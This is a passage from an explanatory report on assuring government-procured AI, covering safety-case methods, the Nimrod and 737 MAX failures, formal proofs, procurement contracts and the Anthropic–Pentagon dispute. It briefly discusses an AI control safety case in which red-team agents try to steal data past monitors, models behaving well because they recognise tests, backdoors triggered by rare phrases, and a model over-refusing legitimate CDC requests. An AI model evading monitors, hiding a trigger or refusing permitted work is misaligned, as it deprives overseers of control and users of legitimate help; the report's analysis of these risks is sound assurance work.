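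The agency could respond by sending inspectors door to door wherever phone service fails and adding evidence that it has enough inspectors, or it could narrow the operating conditions to places with working phones. In both cases, the agency changes how it runs the system in order to support the argument. The risk that remains after such changes is the residual risk, and a named person should decide whether to accept it.

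### Methods for systems that learn

The relief agency's case treats the model as a finished product. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, also covers how developers built it. It has six stages: defining the model's role in the larger system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and part of the argument. For the image aid, "do not miss damaged homes" might become a requirement for 90 percent recall on every common type of roof. At the data stage, the developer would then have to show that the training photographs include enough metal roofs. The method works best for a narrow model whose developer cooperates. An agency that buys a finished commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data.

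York researchers including Habli extended the approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The method covers both general-purpose and narrow models. It places the argument about the model inside one about the whole system, and considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. The relief agency, for example, would have to ask whether the families it leaves out live mainly in poorer districts, which its 2 percent claim does not address. The wider scope makes the case longer and adds trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree.

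UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and independent assessment but sets no pass mark for the product's performance. Its main contribution is a long list of topics and known pitfalls that the developer must address or justify leaving out. The list helps people notice hazards they would not have thought of themselves, but because it was compiled for vehicles, it is of little use in assessing a chatbot that drafts target briefings.

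Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) focuses on the logic of the assurance case. As far as possible, each set of sub-claims should guarantee the claim above it. The case's writers should also search for defeaters and record how they resolved them, stopping when they can think of no realistic new information that would change the decision. This method would have drawn attention to the telephone lines early, because the multiplication depends on them. It cannot guarantee that anyone thinks of every defeater, and the search requires skilled people who are willing to attack their own work.

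*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims and arguments in safety cases into types. One type of claim, like the relief agency's, holds only under stated constraints. A comparative argument infers safety from a comparison, as when an army shows that its analysts make fewer errors with the aid than without it. Naming the type helps a reviewer find the likely weak spot, which for a comparative argument is the choice of reference.

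Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are newer and less settled. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, rated 16 building-block arguments on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Arguments based on monitoring, on testbeds, and on reasoning that a model writes out where people can read it were among the highest rated.

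The UK AI Security Institute has since published templates for parts of such cases. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive data, even if it tries. A red team, whose members play the attacker, builds versions of the agent designed to steal data and tests them against the company's monitoring. The argument holds only if the red team brings out the agent's full ability to steal data, the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from test results to real use.

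This design partly avoids the problem of models behaving well because they recognize a test, since the red team deliberately makes the agent misbehave. Its main weakness is probably its dependence on the red team's skill. If the agent can evade monitors better than the red team can get it to demonstrate, a clean result provides little assurance.

Feakins and colleagues criticize much of this work for starting too late. They say developers of frontier models mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a test such as firing birds at the engine is only one step. They also object to a template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results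 are enough.

The top goal in the paper's own example is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The example covers two dangers, that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and that it deceptively appears to share its developer's aims. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It is an illustration built from published research, so it does not provide assurance for any particular model. Its top goal also has no defined threshold, so nobody could say how much evidence would be enough to meet it.

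The comparison with engines also has limits. Engineers can explain why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, but AI developers have far less theory for predicting how a choice of training data will affect a model's behavior, so they have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues also hope that ALARP can help where any risk of existential catastrophe seems to make the possible loss infinite, but it is hard to see how, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

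Outsiders often cannot check the evidence for a safety claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. A reader would need the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, among other things, to evaluate it. Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the scoring rules. They have good reasons not to publish working jailbreaks, but they could show them to an assessor in confidence. Without that, the claim does not amount to assurance, because assurance has to be open to inspection by others.

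### The Nimrod and paper safety

The most serious charge against safety cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that the fire started when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

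The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave's 2009 report called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings, according to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec.

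Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated the question as already settled. A long record is evidence about dangers that appear often, but it is weak evidence about a rare combination of a leak and a hot surface. Buyers of AI can easily make the same assumption about a commercial model that millions of people already use, even though hardly any of them use it to select targets.

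The Nimrod case also shows that an independent adviser and a large budget do not ensure a serious effort. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the report as finding problems with "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, not just the Nimrod's.

Haddon-Cave found that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The report recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to change the writers' attitude. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on how one approaches it. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but a safeguard that depends on the right attitude is weakest in an organisation that badly wants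 to deploy, where officials need it most.

Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from writing the safety case at the end. If engineers start it at the design stage, keep a log of hazards and update the argument until the system retires, the case can still affect decisions. An agency could check whether it does by asking what the team changed because of it. If nothing changed, either the system was unusually safe or the writers were not looking for problems.

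The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a more radical reply. He thinks that arguing for safety distorts people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides want the evidence gathered before anyone has decided what it should show. But collecting raw evidence would not have exposed the relief agency's problem with telephones, because somebody had to write down that the conclusion depended on the telephones.

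Others have suggested that a second team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for an official to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason for caution, but they do not show that paying a critic would waste money. For the image aid, a small team with no stake in the launch and a month to find defeaters could serve much of the same purpose.

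### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof leaves much less room for wishful thinking because it shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers, and a computer checks each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs previously required years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

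The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, verified them. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checker rejects invalid steps. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. Claude also found and patched bugs.

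No amount of fuzzing could achieve this. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so even a trillion clean tests would leave almost all of them untried. For the image aid, a similar proof could cover the library that opens photograph files. If the proof's assumptions held, an enemy could not use a specially crafted photograph to corrupt memory through the code it covers.

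Those conditions belong in the safety case. The proofs cover single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor, and they don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Most government servers use different processors, which need differently compiled code, so a proof about the RISC-V version would not automatically carry over. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the software engineer Alperen Keles says people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux, among other things. Proving facts about compiled code does at least remove the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code for the machine. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

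The statement being proved can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Any conclusion follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

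Tolmach and Klaus also cite a benchmark in which frontier models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. The descriptions scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in arguing that experts are needed, but anyone can check the algebra. Anthropic and Theorem reduced the risk of a wrong statement by working from existing fuzz tests and the compiled code. An official who receives a proof should have someone independent read what it states, but can rely on the checker to verify the steps.

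No proof of this kind covers the image model's classifications, because there is no full specification to check them against. Researchers can prove narrower properties of some neural networks, for example that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph will change its label. Such a proof would help against an enemy who tampers with images, but not if the original label was wrong, since the model would give the same wrong label to every slightly altered copy.

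Proof is more useful for simple safeguards placed around a model. The army could add a filter that blocks any proposed target within 500 metres of a site on a protected list, and engineers could prove that no such target gets through. The proof would not cover errors in the list. If the list still showed a school as a barracks, the filter would work as specified and let the school through as a target.

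## What buyers reward and what contracts can demand

An official can examine training data, test results or a safety case only if the vendor hands them over. The time to secure the right to see them is before the agency signs the contract, which is also when it knows least about the product. The vendor knows which photographs it trained the image aid on, which versions failed and what earlier customers complained about, while the agency has often seen only a demonstration on photographs that the vendor chose.

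### Why a good product can lose

Suppose, with invented figures, that equal numbers of good and poor vendors offer the relief agency an image aid. A good aid is worth $10 million to the agency and costs $7 million to supply, because its vendor labels images from many regions. A poor one is worth $2 million and costs $1.5 million. If the agency can't tell them apart, the average value of an aid is:

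0.5 × $10 million + 0.5 × $2 million = $6 million

The agency won't pay more than that, so the good vendors drop out. Once the agency realizes that only poor aids are left, it will pay at most $2 million. Economists call this adverse selection. Buying a good aid would have created $3 million of value and buying a poor one $0.5 million, so a test that reliably separated the two would be worth up to $2.5 million.

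Real markets rarely fail this completely, because vendors have reputations to protect and buyers can ask for trials. The vendor may not know how its aid will perform on the agency's own storms either, in which case a test informs both sides. But a buyer who cannot measure quality will tend to choose by price, delivery date and promises. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy makes getting new models into use within 30 days of release "a primary procurement criterion". Anyone can check a release date without the experts and test data needed to check reliability.

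Courtney, a US Navy officer, also says that a vendor may get little credit for good evidence. Each US military service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy could adapt it for ship turbines without even reading the Air Force's case. The Navy would be right to run some tests of its own, since a ship is a different setting. But a vendor has less reason to pay for thorough evidence if the next customer may ignore it.

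### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. It chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common each problem is across the government. It also did not measure how often a worse product beat a better one.

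The auditors also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce to identify the main difficulties. They selected problems that most of the five agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then confirmed that all five agencies faced them.

| Problem area | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| Access to technical experts | VA staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. |
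| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share its damage-assessment tool's output with other federal and state partners. |
| Slow, traditional contracting | VA leaders said that a standard contract can take two years to award. |
| Requirements and contract terms | Maven's early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account. |
| Early testing and continuous evaluation | Officials at NIST, the federal standards institute, said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. |
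| Price and overall cost | One proposal would have charged the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for a targeting aid. |

The VA's difficulty with selection criteria most closely matches the theory, because staff who cannot describe a better system cannot reward it. But a high price is much easier to spot than low recall, and the Army had no trouble assessing the $300,000 fee. It calculated that licences for the whole fleet would cost more than $500 million a year and rejected the proposal.

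Maven's managers are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

When FEMA bought a generative AI tool to help draft plans for reducing disaster risk in local communities, officials used an existing contract because they judged that a new one would take too long to meet key deadlines. That limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. They may have been right about the deadlines, but they gave up a right to evidence that they could not easily get back. FEMA has since retired the tool.

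The VA seems to have been right to retire a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. It did so in January 2023, before full use, because the tool did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. But officials did not record what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons. An agency may therefore have no earlier lessons to draw on when it buys from a vendor that can learn from its sales to many agencies.

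Two programs measured quality before committing much money. Maven officials awarded relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to chatbots from several companies, and its team runs a suite of reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. The team also repeats performance tests over time, partly to see whether new model versions justify their often much higher prices.

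Both methods reduce the vendor's advantage, because the buyer produces its own evidence while it can still walk away. The evidence that they work is limited to officials' descriptions of their own programs. GAO did not compare the resulting systems with ones agencies bought without such trials.

### What the budget office asks buyers to do

The White House budget office (OMB) addressed many of these problems in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Agencies are supposed to determine early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact AI and tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. Contracts are also supposed to cover testing, data rights and protection against becoming dependent on one vendor, according to JD Supra's legal briefing *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

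Summaries of the memorandum differ on how firmly it requires a test before the award. GAO's lists such tests among the steps agencies are "encouraged" to take, whereas JD Supra's lists them among the subjects that solicitations and contracts must address. An agency in a hurry could treat the tests as optional.

M-25-22 also states that independent evaluations should use realistic data hidden from the vendor. To follow this rule, the relief agency could set aside photographs of 1,000 homes that its inspectors visited after a recent storm. If the aid runs on the vendor's servers, though, the agency has to send the photographs there to test it. The vendor wouldn't receive the answers, but it could label the images itself and train on them before the next test.

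The agency could avoid this by running the model on government computers or by using new photographs each time. It could also rely on a contract term that limits the use of non-public government data to train commercial AI, which JD Supra lists among the memorandum's requirements. But an agency that can't see the vendor's training process would struggle to detect a breach.

There is little evidence on whether agencies comply with the memorandum. It applies to solicitations issued at least 180 days after its release, according to the National Law Review, or from about the end of September 2025. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their policies. All the contracts in GAO's sample predate the memorandum, and GAO reviewed agency policies as of September 2025, before the deadline. The study therefore can't show whether the new rules have improved purchasing.

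M-25-22 calls on agencies to share what they learn through a GSA repository, but officials at all four agencies said they were not prepared to do so. The agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to collect lessons, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO also notes that the VA missed a chance to save billions of dollars by not fully implementing an earlier OMB purchasing policy.

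Other instructions may work against the memorandum. In 2025 the White House told agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable and to consolidate purchasing through GSA. Shared contracts are faster, but a buyer may be unable to add the tests it needs, as FEMA found. GSA could write strong testing rights into a shared contract once, for every agency that uses it. Officials told GAO they would welcome vetted terms of this kind.

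The Pentagon can also use agreements that fall outside the normal purchasing regulation, as it did in July 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Such agreements attract firms that do not usually sell to the government, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A contract also determines what the buyer may do with a product. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a provision, a vendor cannot prohibit lawful uses of its product.

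The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used its model. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions, the company agreed to drop most but kept these two.

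Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also said that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it as a potential source of sabotage, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military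 contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The strongest reason for the Pentagon's clause is democratic accountability. Voters, Congress and the courts can hold a government responsible for how it fights, but they have much less control over a company's terms of service. AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse to sell to it. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot become part of military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

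There is also a practical argument against vendor limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. A commander mid-operation may not have time to call. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. The military used a different version, but the incident shows that a vendor's safeguards can accidentally obstruct legitimate work.

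However, a model can do a lawful task badly, and its developer may have seen failures in testing that a buyer would discover only in the field. This argument supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons better than its position on surveillance, which was partly a judgement about what the law ought to allow. Anthropic's knowledge was also limited because it could not observe Claude at work on military systems.

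Hegseth's comparison with other vendors shows how adverse selection can affect warnings as well as products. A vendor that has raised no concerns may have a more reliable model, be more willing to take risks, or not have looked for problems. If the Pentagon favours vendors that stay silent, it will probably hear fewer warnings.

A contract could permit any lawful use of a model without the vendor vouching that the model is reliable for every use. The vendor would list the uses for which its tests show the model to be unreliable and hand over the results. An official who approved one of those uses would accept the risk in writing. The government would still make the decision, and it would have the information it needs. This would probably not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, which said that giving up its limits would contradict its values, but it might work for a vendor whose only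 concern is reliability.

### Where the court cases stand

The Pentagon relied on two laws for the designation, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the designation under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that the law concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

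Testing played a part in that case. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is deployed. The government eventually said its real concern was a future version that Anthropic might have "poisoned". Lin noted that the official record contained no explanation of why testing would miss hidden biases.

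On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

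On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

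The fear Katsas described is an extreme form of the buyer's usual problem. A vendor could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, and a test without that phrase would not reveal the problem. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is technically no riskier than any other model whose workings a buyer cannot inspect. If testing cannot rule out sabotage by Anthropic, the same is true of its competitors, and the Pentagon has to trust whichever vendor it uses.

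In June 2026, while these cases were under way, the White House extended its approach to other national security contracts through NSPM-11, the memorandum that also defines reliability and robustness. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), officials are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Those policies include reliable AI, so officials could in principle use the provision against a vendor whose products keep failing, but the law firm reads it as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

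NSPM-11 also requires contract clauses that prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system on which national security agencies rely. This could help assurance, because a vendor could not replace a tested model without the agency's agreement. But a vendor who discovered a dangerous fault would also be unable to switch the model off. The contract should therefore oblige the vendor to report such faults at once, and the agency needs someone on duty who can act on the report.

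### Terms that make quality pay

An acceptance test makes payment depend on a result that both sides defined before signing. Suppose the relief agency's contract requires the aid to find at least 180 of 200 damaged homes in photographs that the vendor has not seen. If the results for different homes are independent, an aid with a true recall of 86 percent has about a 6 percent chance of passing. One with a recall of exactly 90 percent would fail about 44 percent of the time. A vendor that wants a 95 percent chance of passing needs a recall of about 93 percent, so it has a reason to exceed the 90 percent minimum.

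The contract also has to limit the number of attempts. If the vendor of the 86 percent aid could try ten times, with new photographs each time, its chance of passing at least once would be about 46 percent (1 − 0.94^10).

Payment for performance in the field extends this incentive beyond delivery. M-25-22 tells agencies to consider contract incentives, though GAO's study doesn't report how well such payments work for AI. The relief agency could pay a fee b for each damaged home the aid correctly flags and deduct a penalty c for each false flag. If the aid puts the chance of damage at p, the vendor gains by flagging the home when:

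b × p > c × (1 − p), which means p > c ÷ (b + c)

With a fee of $20 and a penalty of $5, the vendor gains by flagging any home with more than a 20 percent chance of damage. With a penalty of $180, it would flag only homes with more than a 90 percent chance, and many families would go without help. The agency should therefore set the two amounts by comparing the harm of missing a damaged home with the cost of a wasted visit. The vendor will probably charge more for taking on this risk, and a small company may decide not to bid.

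The same scheme would be dangerous for the army, because a fee for each target would reward the vendor for proposing more of them, and nobody might ever check whether a strike hit the right target. The army could instead withhold part of a fixed fee until the aid passes regular tests with army analysts. USAi pays by use, which GSA expects to be cheaper than licences because most employees won't use the chatbots much, but a vendor paid this way can earn as much from a wrong answer as from a right one.

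Data rights determine whether an agency can check a system and warn others about it. The relief agency should own, or at least be free to share, the aid's outputs, the test results and its inspectors' corrections. Otherwise it could end up like FEMA, which could not give state partners the output of its own tool. It would also have more trouble testing a competitor's product on the same homes. Some experienced officials told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms.

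Agencies also need notice of model changes. Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services, and although an agency can stop paying for a service that performs poorly, the vendor may be able to replace the model without staff noticing. The contract should name the tested version and require the vendor to announce changes early enough for the agency to repeat the acceptance test. The vendor should also have to keep the old version available until the new one passes. Vendors will resist supporting old versions indefinitely, so the two sides would have to agree on an end date.

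A right to withdraw does little good if an agency cannot manage without the product. Even after calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. An agency can shorten its own transition by requiring the vendor to supply data in a form other products can read and to help with the move. The relief agency would also have to keep enough inspectors to work without the product, and no contract with the vendor can provide them.

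## Who does the testing: independence, access and staff

A contract can give the relief agency the right to test the image aid, but someone still has to run the tests. The vendor is often the cheapest choice because its engineers know the model and already have the equipment, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

A tester's independence depends on who pays the tester, who picks the tests, who sees the results and who can stop the release. If a vendor hires an honest laboratory but supplies the test photographs itself, the laboratory may count every error correctly and still report a useless number. If the laboratory sends its report only to the vendor, the agency may never hear about a failure. Even if the agency does hear, the launch will go ahead on schedule if nobody has the power to delay it.

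An arrangement can be weak on one of these points and still work. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, for example, but the auditors follow standards the companies did not write, and shareholders can read the auditors' opinion. A government office with no financial stake can still fail if it has too few staff or sees only what the developer chooses to show it.

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

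The best-known case of a regulator leaving much of the testing to the maker is that of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved did not learn from data, so investigators could trace its errors more easily than those of an image model.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets some manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and about 1,500 of its employees worked under it while Boeing paid and promoted them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

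The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

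The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Aviation rules forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but this works only if someone classifies the failure correctly. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Designers may allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 350 aircraft, slightly smaller than the MAX fleet in early 2019, flies about a million hours a year if each aircraft flies eight hours a day. Such a failure could therefore happen about ten times a year across the fleet and still be within the limit.

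Boeing justified the classification by assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US House transportation committee disclosed in its final report (2020) that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in both crashes had to deal with those alarms while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

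Boeing was under strong commercial pressure. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey cited by the House committee, 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees with delegated authority perceived potential undue pressure.

However, the FAA also had independent information and did not act on it decisively. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

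Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots now train in a simulator for a malfunction.

A 2020 law changed the delegation system without ending it. The FAA must approve the employees who do delegated work, and managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must also validate assumptions about how people will respond. An army could similarly let the image aid's vendor run routine accuracy tests while army staff test whether reviewers catch the aid's errors.

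There are good reasons to keep some delegation. Boeing's engineers know details that an outsider would need months to learn, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. The agency has relied on delegates for decades, and flying became much safer over that time. But in 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that some Boeing employees with delegated authority still feared retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, a task the agency had reserved for its own inspectors since 2019.

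### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that the people buying a weapon would not also make the final judgment on its test results. The Senate approved the office 91 to 5, after problems such as rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and failed tests of an anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

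The office approves the operational test plans of major weapons programs, and by law such a program cannot go into full-rate production until the director has reported on the results. But the director cannot veto production, and a senior official can approve it despite a damning report. Congress then at least knows what problems the official accepted.

On 27 May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to cut most of its staff and all its contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

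Published staffing figures disagree, mainly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | May 2025 | After the order | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, as the press and the Senate letter report them | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Authorized civilian posts, adding up the units in GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| All staff, including uniformed personnel | about 94 | 46 | no figure |

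The Pentagon cut 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and later restored 15. The letter cites a GAO briefing slide for the 126, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of those posts were filled. The units in GAO's table account for only 89 posts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes two directorates that disappeared, and the other 37 posts probably belonged to them, but the table does not confirm this.

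The figures for all staff come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), published a year before the audit. Its starting total of 94 includes military staff but is still lower than the 106 filled civilian posts, so the magazine must have counted differently.

The number of programs on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. The office removed some programs because testing was complete or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, it now has 3.8 programs for each authorized civilian post, counting the 15 restored posts, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

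The contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, had done much of the analysis. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses told staff the Pentagon had terminated all the institute's work for DOT&E. The institute also managed the Pentagon's test data, and the stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to the data for about two months.

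In his memorandum, Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. Even at $250,000 per post, eliminating 96 civilian posts would save $24 million a year, so most of the savings would have to come from contractors and other spending. In their August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the reorganization.

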